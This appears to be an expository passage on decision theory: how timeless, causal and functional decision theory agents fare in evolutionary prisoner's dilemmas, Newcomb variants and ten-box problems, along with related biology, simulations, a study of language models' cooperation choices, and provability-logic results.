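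Both types now have the same number of children, so the payoffs don't bring the TDT share back up. If it rises above 0.2 by chance, cooperation resumes and the CDT agents outbreed the TDT agents again. The TDT share can therefore stay anywhere below 0.2, but not above it. TDT agents survive among defectors because they defect too, whereas an agent that always cooperates would get 0 and die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that unconditional defection in the one-shot game is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of defectors eliminates any small group of invaders with a different unconditional strategy.

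The CDT agents also end up worse off. The first of them had 5.95 children each, and their descendants in generation 26 have one.

### Orthonormal's three-player game

In August 2011 a LessWrong contributor called orthonormal described a game in which defectors end up with half the population even though TDT agents can recognise them.

Omega picks three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories of earlier games, shows each of them the source code of the other two, and privately asks each one to cooperate or defect. Defecting gets an agent 2 children, while cooperating gets it none but gives each of the other two players 3. The children join the population with their parent's decision theory, and the parents don't return. Every agent wants as many children of its own as possible, and doesn't care about its other relatives or about agents that share its decision theory.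 Orthonormal added this condition to rule out cooperation between relatives, so that any cooperation would come from the decision theory alone.

The population consists of TDT agents and DefectBots, which are programs that always defect. A CDT agent makes the same moves as a DefectBot here. The TDT agents are linked, so they compare all cooperating with all defecting:

| Players | TDT agents' move | Children per TDT agent | Children per DefectBot |
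|---|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | Cooperate | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents, one DefectBot | Cooperate | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two DefectBots | Defect | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | – | – | 2 |

Most of the trouble comes from the second row. If the two TDT agents defect, they have 2 children each, and if they cooperate, each gets 3 from the other. They know the third player is a DefectBot, but they can't help each other without helping it. Their cooperation gives each of them one extra child and the DefectBot six.

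Let p be the share of TDT agents. A TDT agent's two partners are both TDT agents with probability p², one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), and both DefectBots with probability (1 − p)². Its expected number of children is:

6p² + 3 × 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 2p + 2p²

A DefectBot has 8 children if both its partners are TDT agents and 2 otherwise, so its expected number is:

8p² + 2(1 − p²) = 2 + 6p²

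TDT agents and DefectBots each have 3.5 children when 2p = 4p², or p = 1/2. At p = 0.25 the TDT agents have more, about 2.63 children to 2.38. At p = 0.75 the DefectBots have more, about 5.38 to 4.63. The population therefore moves towards an even split from either side.

In a population without DefectBots, each TDT agent would have 6 children. Orthonormal wrote that at the even split, TDT agents reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they would manage on their own. This is correct if you count all TDT births in a game. At the even split, an average of 1.5 of the three players are TDT agents, and each has an average of 3.5 children, which makes 5.25 births. That is 29% of the 18 births in a game with three TDT agents. Each agent's loss is smaller, since 3.5 is 58% of 6.

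The result can be much more lopsided. Suppose that defecting gives an agent 200 children, while cooperating gives each of the others 201. Two TDT agents who meet a DefectBot still cooperate, because 201 is more than 200, and the DefectBot gets 200 + 402 = 602. A TDT agent expects 200 + 2p + 200p² children and a DefectBot expects 200 + 402p². These are equal at p = 1/101, so there are a hundred DefectBots for every TDT agent. Each agent then has about 200.04 children, compared with 402 in a pure TDT population.

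If you swap the two payoffs, so that defecting brings a player 201 children and cooperating brings each of the others 200, the TDT agents win completely. They now cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents, because two of them facing a DefectBot prefer to defect. DefectBots never have more than 201 children, while TDT agents average 201 + 199p². The TDT agents do badly in the first version because two of them will cooperate beside a defector to gain one extra child each.

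### CliqueBots

Orthonormal then added a third type, the CliqueBot, which cooperates if both of the other players are CliqueBots and defects otherwise. It doesn't simulate the other players or reason about what they will do. TDT agents treat it as they would a DefectBot, since nothing they do will make it cooperate with them.

If c is the share of CliqueBots, the expected numbers of children are:

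| Type | Expected children | With a third of each type |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | 2 + 2p + 2p² | 2.89 |
| DefectBot | 2 + 6p² | 2.67 |
| CliqueBot | 2 + 6p² + 4c² | 3.11 |

CliqueBots exploit pairs of TDT agents just as DefectBots do, but they also have 6 children each when three of them meet. They therefore average 4c² more children than DefectBots at any mixture, so the DefectBots dwindle. Once the DefectBots are gone, c = 1 − p, and CliqueBots average 8p² − 10p + 4 more children than TDT agents. This difference is always at least 0.875, so the TDT agents disappear too, even if they start as a large majority.

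CliqueBots aren't the best possible program, though. Commenters pointed out that they do worse than TDT agents when playing with CooperateBots, which always cooperate. Two TDT agents and a CooperateBot all cooperate and have 6 children each, while two CliqueBots playing with a CooperateBot defect and have 5 each. Another commenter imagined two kinds of CliqueBot, each cooperating only with its own kind. Either kind can stay dominant in a population where it is already established, and no newcomer can beat both. The TDT agents have a more specific problem, which is that they lose to a program as simple as DefectBot in a game where everyone can read everyone's code.

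### Maximising an amount and maximising a share

Orthonormal explained the puzzle a few days later in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), a post mostly about ethics. The puzzle's measure of TDT was long-term success, but the agents cared only about their immediate children. A TDT agent has the most children if it tolerates a DefectBot, but doing so fills the population with DefectBots that its grandchildren will have to play with. TDT agents that care about distant descendants will cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents, and will crowd out the DefectBots.

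The payoffs show how far ahead the agents have to look. If TDT agents refuse to cooperate beside a DefectBot, they have 2 + 4p² children each and DefectBots have 2. At the even split this costs each TDT agent half a child, since it has 3 instead of 3.5. But the TDT share now rises, to 60% in the next generation and 72% in the one after. If all the TDT agents in every generation follow the same policy, each founder's descendants number:

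| Generation | Tolerating DefectBots | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 203 |
| 5 | 525 | 1,104 |

An agent that counts its descendants three generations ahead should still tolerate DefectBots, and one that counts them four generations ahead should refuse. This fits the caveat in Orthonormal's post that refusing may not be worthwhile if the agents suspect that Omega will soon end the game, or if they discount the future heavily. With payoffs of 200 and 201, refusing would take thousands of generations to become worthwhile, because only about one game in a million has three TDT players at the hundred-to-one equilibrium.

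Some commenters thought there was nothing to explain. The agents' goal was to have children, and they had as many as they could. Making up a large share of the population wasn't part of that goal, and judging the players by it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a zero-sum game. Another commenter replied that short-sightedness was only part of the problem. If one policy gives you X descendants and a majority, and another gives you X + 1 descendants and a minority, an agent that maximises descendants picks the second, however far ahead it looks. By the standard used in Orthonormal's puzzle, that agent loses. This commenter thought the agents should maximise their type's share of the next generation.

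In the three-player game, both goals lead to the same policy, given enough patience. Two TDT agents produce 6 of the 14 children in their game if they tolerate a DefectBot and 4 of 6 if they refuse, so an agent that maximises its type's share also refuses.

The goals of having more descendants and having a larger share of the population conflict in the blind two-player game, where a TDT agent can't single out defectors and must cooperate with everyone or with nobody. Suppose the population starts half TDT and half CDT, and the TDT agents cooperate until they fall below their threshold, which takes four generations. By then each TDT founder has about 9.8 descendants and each CDT founder has about 61, so the TDT share is 14%. If the TDT agents had defected from the start, each founder would have one descendant and the TDT share would still be 50%.

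Which goal makes sense depends on whether the environment can support every child. If it supports only a fixed number of agents, most of those children die, and a TDT founder that cooperates can expect only about 0.28 surviving descendants in the fourth generation, compared with one if it defects. Cooperation lowers the TDT share whenever q is below 1, so when the population is fixed, TDT agents who want surviving descendants should defect as soon as any CDT agents appear. Measured in surviving descendants, their game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because extra births throughout the population don't help anyone when the total is fixed.

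Even an agent that only wants children may have reason to care about the mixture. One commenter noted that the puzzle doesn't say whether Omega works through a whole generation at a time. If Omega returns each trio's children before drawing the next trio, an agent still waiting for its turn may play with them. That agent would then care how many DefectBots the earlier players had tolerated, and it couldn't work out its best policy by looking at one trio in isolation.

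Orthonormal's explanation defends TDT against the charge of failing at its own goals, and with a longer view the TDT agents beat DefectBots whenever they can recognise them. A longer view helps less against CliqueBots. TDT agents who refuse to help outsiders have 2 + 4p² children and CliqueBots have 2 + 4c², so the more numerous type wins. With 40% TDT agents and 60% CliqueBots, the numbers are 2.64 and 3.44. Orthonormal called this "at least a fair fight", but it is no better than fair for the TDT agents unless other cooperators are present. In the blind game, a longer view doesn't help the TDT agents grow at all.

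The puzzle also depends on players being paid in children. Orthonormal notes that if Omega handed out utility directly, tolerating DefectBots would be the best policy in both the short and long run, because payoffs would not affect who plays later. The same is true of Newcomb's problem as long as the winners don't use their money to have more children.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Biologists have long had an answer to when cooperators outbreed defectors, and it is closely connected to decision theory. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a founding text of evidential decision theory, provided the right framework for evolution with correlated strategies. Skyrms sets out the details in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), and recommends the economist Theodore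 Bergstrom's "The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation" (2003) for a fuller treatment.

If individuals pair up at random, a strategy's expected number of offspring is the average of its payoffs, weighted by each opposing strategy's share of the population. If they don't, the weights are the probabilities of meeting each opposing strategy given the individual's own strategy. An EDT agent does the same calculation when it weights outcomes by their probability given its act. The calculation is uncontroversial in evolution because the probabilities describe who meets whom.

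Write Pr(C|C) for a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator, and Pr(C|D) for a defector's. Assortment is the difference between them:

r = Pr(C|C) − Pr(C|D)

With Dai's payoffs, a cooperator expects 5 × Pr(C|C) and a defector expects 1 + 5 × Pr(C|D). If r is Pr(C|C) − Pr(C|D), the cooperator's lead is 5r − 1, so cooperators gain on defectors when r is above 0.2. This is a case of Hamilton's rule, under which cooperation spreads when r × benefit > cost. Here the cost of cooperating is 1 point and the benefit to the other player is 5, whatever the other player does.

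Suppose that half the population cooperates. With random pairing, r is 0, and cooperators get 2.5 while defectors get 3.5. If r is 0.3, cooperators meet a cooperator 65% of the time and defectors meet a cooperator 35% of the time, so cooperators get 3.25 and defectors get 2.75. As long as r stays above 0.2, cooperators do better than defectors whatever their share of the population, so they keep gaining until they have taken over.

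The threshold for the TDT agents' own decision was also 0.2, but it applied to q. A TDT agent's chance of meeting a cooperator is q if the linked agents all cooperate and 0 if they all defect. This difference of q plays the role in its decision that r plays in Hamilton's rule, so it cooperates when 5q > 1. But the CDT agents live in the same world and meet cooperators just as often, so the difference between the two types' chances is q − q = 0. A TDT agent can be right that cooperating gets it more than defecting would, and still have fewer children than its CDT neighbours.

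Skyrms quotes Hamilton on both points. In 1971 Hamilton wrote that natural selection consistently rewards selfishness in a prisoner's dilemma between players who meet at random. In 1975 he added that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because some gene makes them prefer the same habitat.

The outcome depends on who meets whom, not on how much players care about their relatives. Hamilton's 1971 paper put it in terms of caring, with a shortcut in which you add a fraction of your partner's payoff to your own, the fraction being how closely you are related. Skyrms shows that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose clones play a game with T = 7, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. For clones the fraction is 1, so the shortcut gives each player 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 when the moves differ,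 which suggests a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. But if clones only ever meet their own type, cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, so cooperation wins. Who meets whom also explains why Omega's paperclip and staple programs could cooperate in 2009 without caring about each other's goals.

The same accounting explains the even split in orthonormal's game. TDT agents create some assortment because they can read code. A TDT agent meets 2p cooperators per game on average, while a DefectBot meets 2p². Each cooperator is worth 3 children, so the TDT agent gains 6p(1 − p) more children from cooperators than the DefectBot does. But it gives up 2 children whenever it cooperates, for an average loss of 2(2p − p²). At p = 1/2, the gain and the loss are both 1.5. At p = 0.9, the gain is only 0.54 and the loss is 1.98. When nearly everyone is a TDT agent, a DefectBot usually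 plays with two of them, and it benefits because they still cooperate even though they recognise it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument for cooperating with someone like yourself "more obviously cogent" in evolution than in decision theory, and describes arrangements that produce assortment without any reasoning. In one, players on a grid play their four neighbours and copy whichever neighbour scored highest. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator gets 3R + S and a defector gets 3P + T. With Dai's payoffs that is 15 against 9, so the defectors at the border become cooperators and the border moves outwards.

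Recognition is less secure when agents can fake the signal it relies on. The encyclopedia describes a model by Arthur Robson in which mutants give a secret signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and defect against everyone else. They take over a population of defectors much as CliqueBots would. Then a new mutant gives the signal but defects anyway, and cooperation collapses. Santos and colleagues later found that a second signal can start the process again, and that cooperation predominates if there are many possible signals and mutations are slow. CliqueBots don't have this problem because they read source code, and a program can't copy all of a CliqueBot's code without being a CliqueBot itself.

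*Redefining Fitness* (2025) returns to the subject using information theory. It compares three prisoner's dilemmas: one between statistically independent players, one in a well-mixed population where everybody has the same chance of cooperating, and one where the players' strategies are correlated. The outcome is qualitatively different in each.

### Simulations with agents that reason from similarity

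Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population that included agents following functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of TDT. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 1. A third of the 10,000 agents followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT agents would, and a third always cooperated. Before each game, every player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. After each generation's 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gave another 0.1% a new type at random.

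In the first generation, the expected score per game was 6.8 points for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. An FDT agent averages 6.7 against another FDT agent, while a defector averages only 4.3 against an FDT agent because the signal usually identifies it as a defector. Cooperators lose most of their points to the other two types. Topper reports that FDT came to dominate the population over 750 generations.

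Topper then made the conditions harder. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually took over. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When CDT agents started with a nine-to-one majority, FDT agents still won if mutation was switched on, but without it the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

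Topper concludes that CDT is open to invasion and FDT is not. The nine-to-one run is weaker evidence for this than it looks. While the FDT agents are defecting, they score the same as CDT agents, so selection can't make them more common. Mutations can still increase their share, because they assign types uniformly and so push a lopsided population towards equal shares. Topper observed that FDT agents began cooperating when the two groups were about equal, and from then on selection could also increase their share.

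Topper also writes that FDT never does worse than CDT, but whether that is true depends on the signal. If there were no signal and the FDT agents' share of the population, q, were above one half, they would cooperate, because they would average 1 + 6q by cooperating and 4 by defecting. CDT agents would then average 4 + 6q, which is 3 points more than the FDT agents. The runs with weak signals never reached this case because they started with a minority of FDT agents. Topper acknowledges another oddity in the design, which is that the FDT agents respond to the signal itself. Even in a population made up entirely of FDT agents, they defect whenever the signal is wrong, and they average 6.7 when they could average 7.

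Topper also simulated a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, with 3,000 agents split evenly between FDT and CDT. The predictor judged each agent with 99% accuracy, and the boxes held 1,000 and 10,000. The expected payoff was 9,910 for FDT agents and 1,100 for CDT agents, and FDT took over quickly. CDT agents could not profit from the FDT agents' one-boxing, because each agent's payoff depended on a prediction about that agent alone.

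More recently, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave the same kind of problem to nine language models. They told each model how similar it was to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, less often at 90%, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

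To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing its move expects the other to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing alone, and at b = 1 the players choose whatever is best for all of them to do together. With Dai's payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 6 = 6 − 5b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 0.2. A player who abandons mutual defection expects 5b, so defection is stable when b is at most 0.2. This is Hamilton's threshold again, except that b represents a belief about the other player instead of a fact about who meets whom.

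Their experiment had no reproduction, so it doesn't show which models would multiply. But it does show that a belief in similarity can be unfounded, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise. If a population contained the six cooperating models and GPT 5.4 mini, and every player was told that its opponent was 100% similar, the six would cooperate with everyone, while GPT 5.4 mini would always defect. At Dai's payoffs, GPT 5.4 mini would score 6 against each of the six, and they would score 0 against it.

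## 2012: a predictor that simulates a timeless agent

CDT agents beat TDT agents at the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs depended on another agent's choice, but lost at Newcomb's problem, where Omega predicted each agent's choice separately. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), by the LessWrong contributor drnickbone, describes a version of Newcomb's problem that CDT agents also win, because Omega fills the boxes according to what a different agent did.

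### Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent

Omega offers you the usual two boxes. Box A always holds $1,000. Omega tells you that before you came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, Omega put $1,000,000 in your box B. If it took both boxes, Omega left your box B empty. Omega doesn't tell you what the simulated agent did.

If you are a TDT agent, your choice is linked to the simulated agent's, so you one-box and get $1,000,000. If you follow any other theory, you can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed and that box B is therefore full, so you take both boxes and get $1,001,000. According to drnickbone, even EDT agents would do this, although they one-box in the original problem.

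| What TDT agents do | Payoff to a TDT agent | Payoff to any other agent that two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | B = $1,000,000 | A + B = $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | A = $1,000 | A = $1,000 |

The TDT agents' one-boxing is worth B − A = $999,000 to a TDT agent and B = $1,000,000 to anyone else. These amounts are nearly equal, but the gap widens if Omega puts more money in box A. If A is $900,000, a TDT agent still one-boxes but gains only $100,000 by doing so, while the others gain the full $1,000,000 and leave with $1,900,000. As A approaches B, the TDT agent's gain approaches zero, and the others leave with almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

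If a TDT agent's algorithm two-boxes, the simulated agent two-boxes too, and the real agent gets $999,000 less than it would by one-boxing. Two-boxing would get it an extra $1,000 only if the simulated agent still one-boxed. Switching theories beforehand doesn't help. When drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent would want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent, a commenter answered that the simulated agent would do the same and two-box, leaving the real agent with $1,000.

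Some readers doubted that the problem made sense, because if Omega is truthful and gives the simulated agent the same speech, there must have been an earlier simulation, and so on without end. A commenter suggested that Omega could describe the rules to everyone and warn them that they might be the simulated agent. One simulation is then enough, because Omega can stop it as soon as the agent chooses and never has to fill the simulated boxes.

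The wording of Omega's speech matters. If Omega had simulated a TDT agent in the *original* Newcomb's problem, a real TDT agent could tell that it was facing a different problem, infer that the simulated agent had one-boxed, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. In drnickbone's version it can't do this, because it can't rule out being the simulated agent. Agents of other kinds know they aren't the simulated agent, because Omega has told them that it simulated a TDT agent.

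Another commenter wanted to also count the simulated agent's winnings, which would give TDT a total of $2,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 for CDT. But Omega doesn't need to pay a simulated agent, and the real agent may not care whether the simulated one is paid.

### Two-boxing only with proof

Later in May 2012, drnickbone proposed a rule called strategy S for a TDT agent that might be the simulated agent. The agent uses all the evidence it has to decide whether it is the simulated agent, two-boxes if it can prove that it isn't, and otherwise one-boxes.

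This works if Omega shows you the simulated agent's source code. Take two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a comment that gives the program's name. Omega simulates Alice and shows her code to everybody, including the simulated Alice. She sees her own code, can't rule out being in the simulation, and one-boxes, so Omega fills box B. The real Alice one-boxes for the same reason and gets $1,000,000. Bob sees a name that isn't his, knows that his choice can't affect what the simulated Alice did, and two-boxes for $1,001,000, as a CDT agent would.

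For drnickbone, "source code" had to include the agent's beliefs, memories, values and computing limits when it entered the room. Even then, it isn't obvious which differences should count. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought that any difference was proof. Another imagined a TDT program that first converts every sum into yen, and thought it should be able to prove that it would choose as the simulated agent did, so the difference wouldn't help it. A program that behaves unusually only near a walrus will also make the usual choice in a room without one. To handle such cases, an agent would need to prove that two programs give the same answer before knowing what the answer is. The second commenter expected this to be extremely hard in general.

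Strategy S fails if Omega keeps the code hidden. Suppose it picks one of N equally likely TDT programs to simulate and doesn't reveal which. No program can prove that it wasn't picked, so they all one-box and a CDT agent again gets $1,000 more than any of them. It might seem that a program should take the risk when N is large. If one program switched to two-boxing while the rest continued to one-box, its expected payoff would be:

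A + (1 − 1/N) × B

This exceeds B when N is greater than B/A, which is 1,000 here. With ten thousand programs, the one that switched would average $1,000,900. But every program has the same evidence and can do the same calculation, so if one switches for this reason, they all do, and each gets $1,000.

Some commenters suggested that the agent look for signs of a simulation, such as errors in the positions of the stars or an unusual rate of cosmic rays. But Omega can put the agent in a sealed room, and drnickbone assumed that Omega had enough computing power to simulate any surroundings the agent could check. Omega could also draw the simulated agent from a population that includes agents using other theories, in which case a TDT agent couldn't object that Omega had singled out TDT.

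### The cost in the prisoner's dilemma

If Alice and Bob treat their choices as separate, they may also defect against each other. drnickbone worried that TDT programs would turn into CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. With Dai's payoffs, if a TDT population split into ten equal groups and each program cooperated only with members of its own group, the average payoff would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 5 if they all cooperated.

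A commenter argued that Alice and Bob could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a program identical to their own except for its name. Their situations are symmetrical, so the same algorithm gives both the same answer, and they cooperate. In front of the boxes, their situations differ because Bob is looking at Alice's code, while the simulated Alice was looking at her own.

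Another commenter objected that Bob seemed to treat Alice as a copy only when it suited him. The reply was that Alice runs the same algorithm as Bob in both games, but faces the same problem as him only in the prisoner's dilemma. drnickbone put it slightly differently, saying that the programs would still be linked in their strategy even when they carried it out differently, but was not completely convinced of this without a formal analysis. There might be games in which some TDT programs would benefit from acting separately and others wouldn't.

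### Choosing as your builder would want

In *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), a contributor called Squark rediscovered the problem in a version where the predictor simulates a UDT agent, and blamed the usual way of setting up UDT. A UDT agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code. Squark thought the agent should instead consider its origin, and make the choice that its builder, while building it, would want it to make.

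Squark used XDT as a placeholder name for the correct decision theory and supposed that Omega fills box B according to what a simulated XDT agent does. The builder can't change what XDT recommends. If XDT two-boxes, box B is empty whichever agent the builder sends in, so a two-boxer gets $1,000 and a one-boxer gets nothing. An XDT agent then does as well as any agent could, and Squark concluded that XDT should two-box here. If Omega simulates a UDT agent instead, box B is full, and the XDT agent gets $1,001,000 by two-boxing.

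A commenter called Manfred saw no reason for XDT to turn down the million. If XDT one-boxed, Omega would fill the box and XDT agents would get $1,000,000, which is less than CDT agents would get but a thousand times more than Squark's XDT agents get. Squark assumed that XDT two-boxes and showed that no builder would then gain by building something else. One-boxing isn't stable in this way, because a builder who knew that XDT one-boxed would prefer to send in an agent that took both boxes. Manfred was instead comparing XDT's two options and picking the better one, so he considered a change to the algorithm rather than a deviation by one agent.

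Another commenter, V_V, pointed out that recognising your own source code lets you cooperate with copies of yourself. Squark replied that two XDT agents would still cooperate if their builders were in symmetrical positions. Dai raised his three-player game, and Squark thought the new theories would correctly defect in it if the person submitting the program counts as the builder.

### Ten boxes

In drnickbone's other problem, TDT agents do much worse. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and you may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the lowest-numbered one.

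The TDT agent's probabilities of picking each of the ten boxes add up to 1, so the lowest can't be more than 10%. That lowest probability is the agent's chance of winning, so it does best by picking each box with a probability of 10%. All ten boxes then tie, and Omega puts the money in box 1. Agents that follow other theories can work this out and take box 1. They get $1,000,000, while the TDT agent gets $100,000 on average, or $10,000 if there are a hundred boxes.

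The timeless agent's disadvantage comes mostly from the rule for ties. If Omega broke ties at random, nobody could tell where the money was and everyone would win 10% of the time. One commenter suggested requiring Omega to estimate the probabilities by running the simulation repeatedly, so that it couldn't detect an exact tie. But Omega could read the code to see where it used random numbers, or treat the boxes as tied if it found no significant difference after a billion runs.

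TDT agents can do better than 10% in some versions by using small differences in their code. Suppose each TDT program calculates a favourite number, 1 or 2, from its source code, so that half of all programs get each number, and always takes the box with that number. If the simulated program's favourite is 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero and Omega puts the money in box 2. If its favourite is 2, the money goes in box 1. A real TDT agent that doesn't know which program Omega simulated takes its own favourite and wins half the time. Other agents don't know either, so they also win half the time.

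This only works if Omega simulates a single program and hides its code. If it pools the results of many TDT programs, boxes 1 and 2 each get half the choices and boxes 3 to 10 get none, so Omega puts the money in box 3. The TDT agents then have to go back to picking at random.

If Omega does reveal the code, the answer depends on which code it showed the simulated program. If the simulated program saw its own code, it picks at random and the money goes in box 1, so any other TDT program can take box 1 and be sure of winning. For the case where the simulated program saw another TDT program's code, drnickbone suggested giving each program an "unlucky number" from 1 to 10, again calculated from its code. Each program would make its own unlucky box the one it is least likely to take. The money would then always be in the simulated program's unlucky box, and the real agent could identify that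 box from the code it sees.

The difficulty comes when the real agent has the same unlucky number. Let ε be a very small probability. The strategy is:

- If your unlucky numbers differ, take the simulated program's unlucky box with probability 1 − ε, never take your own, and share the remaining ε among the other eight.
- If they are the same, take that box with probability 1/10 − ε, and each of the others with probability 1/10 + ε/9.

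The numbers differ nine times out of ten, so the chance of winning is:

9/10 × (1 − ε) + 1/10 × (1/10 − ε) ≈ 0.91

In another variant, Omega runs the simulated program many times, shows it a different program's code each time, and puts the money in the box it took least often overall. A program can take its own unlucky box with probability 1 − ε when the two programs' numbers match, and always take the other program's unlucky box when they don't. It then takes each of the other nine boxes in slightly over a tenth of the runs, and its own in slightly under a tenth. So the money is still in the simulated program's unlucky box, and the real agent wins with probability 9/10 + 1/10 × (1 − ε), which is almost 1.

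| How Omega uses the TDT programs | TDT strategy | TDT agent wins | Others win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates one and hides its code | Favourite number | 50% | 50% |
| Simulates one, shows everyone its code | Random if the code is your own, otherwise box 1 | 10% or 100% | 100% |
| Simulates one in a single situation, having shown it another program's code | Unlucky number | About 91% | 100% |
| Simulates one many times, showing it different code each time | Unlucky number | Nearly 100% | 100% |
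| Pools the results of many programs | Random | 10% | 100% |

In the last three rows, Omega reveals the simulated program's code only in the two unlucky-number cases. drnickbone also thought of having the TDT agents pick one box very slightly less often than the others, choosing that box by a calculation too hard for a CDT agent. This would cut the CDT agent's chance to 10%, but it wouldn't improve the odds of a TDT agent that couldn't do the calculation either.

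### A problem for every decision theory

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out that you can put any decision theory in place of TDT in the ten-box problem, and its followers will win at most 10% of the time, while anyone able to predict them takes the right box. If you patch the theory to handle this problem, Omega can simulate the patched version instead. Another commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because adding an unprovable sentence to a set of axioms for arithmetic gives you a new set with its own unprovable sentence. An agent could avoid this if it had computing powers that Omega lacked, because Omega couldn't simulate it.

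In some problems of this kind, agents using the simulated theory do as well as everyone else. If Omega simulates a CDT agent in the modified Newcomb's problem, that agent two-boxes, so box B is empty and everyone two-boxes for $1,000. Omega could also simulate whoever is choosing between two boxes and put $100 in the box the simulation didn't take. No agent can then do better than picking at random. The ten-box problem supports a stronger conclusion because agents using other theories can get the money.

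Commenters drew different lessons from this. One argued that a problem that can defeat any theory shouldn't count when ranking theories, and that some theories could still be better than others on everything else. Another thought it more important to find out which problems agents will actually face, and preferred to let AI systems keep reasoning about decision theory instead of fixing one theory in advance. In the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*, Manfred concluded from the result that nobody should demand a theory that never loses. Squark still hoped to find one that was optimal for a reasonable class of problems, and thought that giving the agent random numbers would help. If Omega penalises agents for choosing as XDT would, and XDT picks every option with equal probability, all agents do equally well. But this fails if Omega breaks ties by a predictable rule, as it does in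 the ten-box problem.

### "Evil" problems in provability logic

In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. The proof uses provability logic, which describes what Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove. Here, a decision problem is a set of formulas that gives an outcome for each action, and a decision theory is a set of formulas that picks an action based on what can be proved about the problem. A problem is fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

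For any such theory with at least two actions to choose from, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem. Its formulas determine what the theory would do in the same problem, and an agent gets the best outcome if it does anything else and the second-best if it does the same. This definition is circular, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the theory has exactly one answer. The theory therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that takes a different action gets the best. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. So no theory in this framework does as well as possible on every fair problem.

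These agents don't use random numbers. Paul Christiano noted that the evil problem no longer works if an agent can randomise and hide the result from the world, but the ten-box problem avoids this by using the agent's probabilities. Christiano replied that a CDT agent wins there only by thinking for longer than the UDT agent it is predicting. If someone told the UDT agent which box the CDT agent would take, the UDT agent could take the same one. This defence doesn't work for the modified Newcomb's problem. If the real UDT agent learns that the CDT agent two-boxes, the simulated UDT agent learns it too, and if both copy the CDT agent, box B is empty.

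Fallenstein also distinguished two ways of asking whether an agent could have done better. If you replace the agent with a different one, the replacement can get the best outcome in the evil problem. But if the same agent had chosen differently, the simulated agent would have chosen differently too, and the real agent would still have got the second-best outcome.

The next day Fallenstein proved a more encouraging result about "modal UDT", a version of UDT written in provability logic. This agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that it can prove leads to that outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. Fallenstein showed that for every provably fair problem, there is a true statement that, when added to the agent's axioms, lets it get the best outcome available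 to any agent.

The proof is fairly simple. Yudkowsky's ideal agent Gloria knows which outcome each action leads to, but modal UDT may not be able to work this out. If we add these facts to its axioms, modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to something better, because its axioms are true and nothing better is available.

In the modified Newcomb's problem, if Omega simulates modal UDT with the ordinary axioms, the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and one-boxes. Now add the true list as an extra axiom, including the fact that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent with this axiom two-boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega simulated the agent without the axiom. It is in the same position as Bob. But you need to choose the axiom after seeing the problem, and the strengthened agent has an evil problem of its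 own. The two theorems are therefore compatible, since each fair problem has a version of modal UDT that solves it, even though no single version solves them all.

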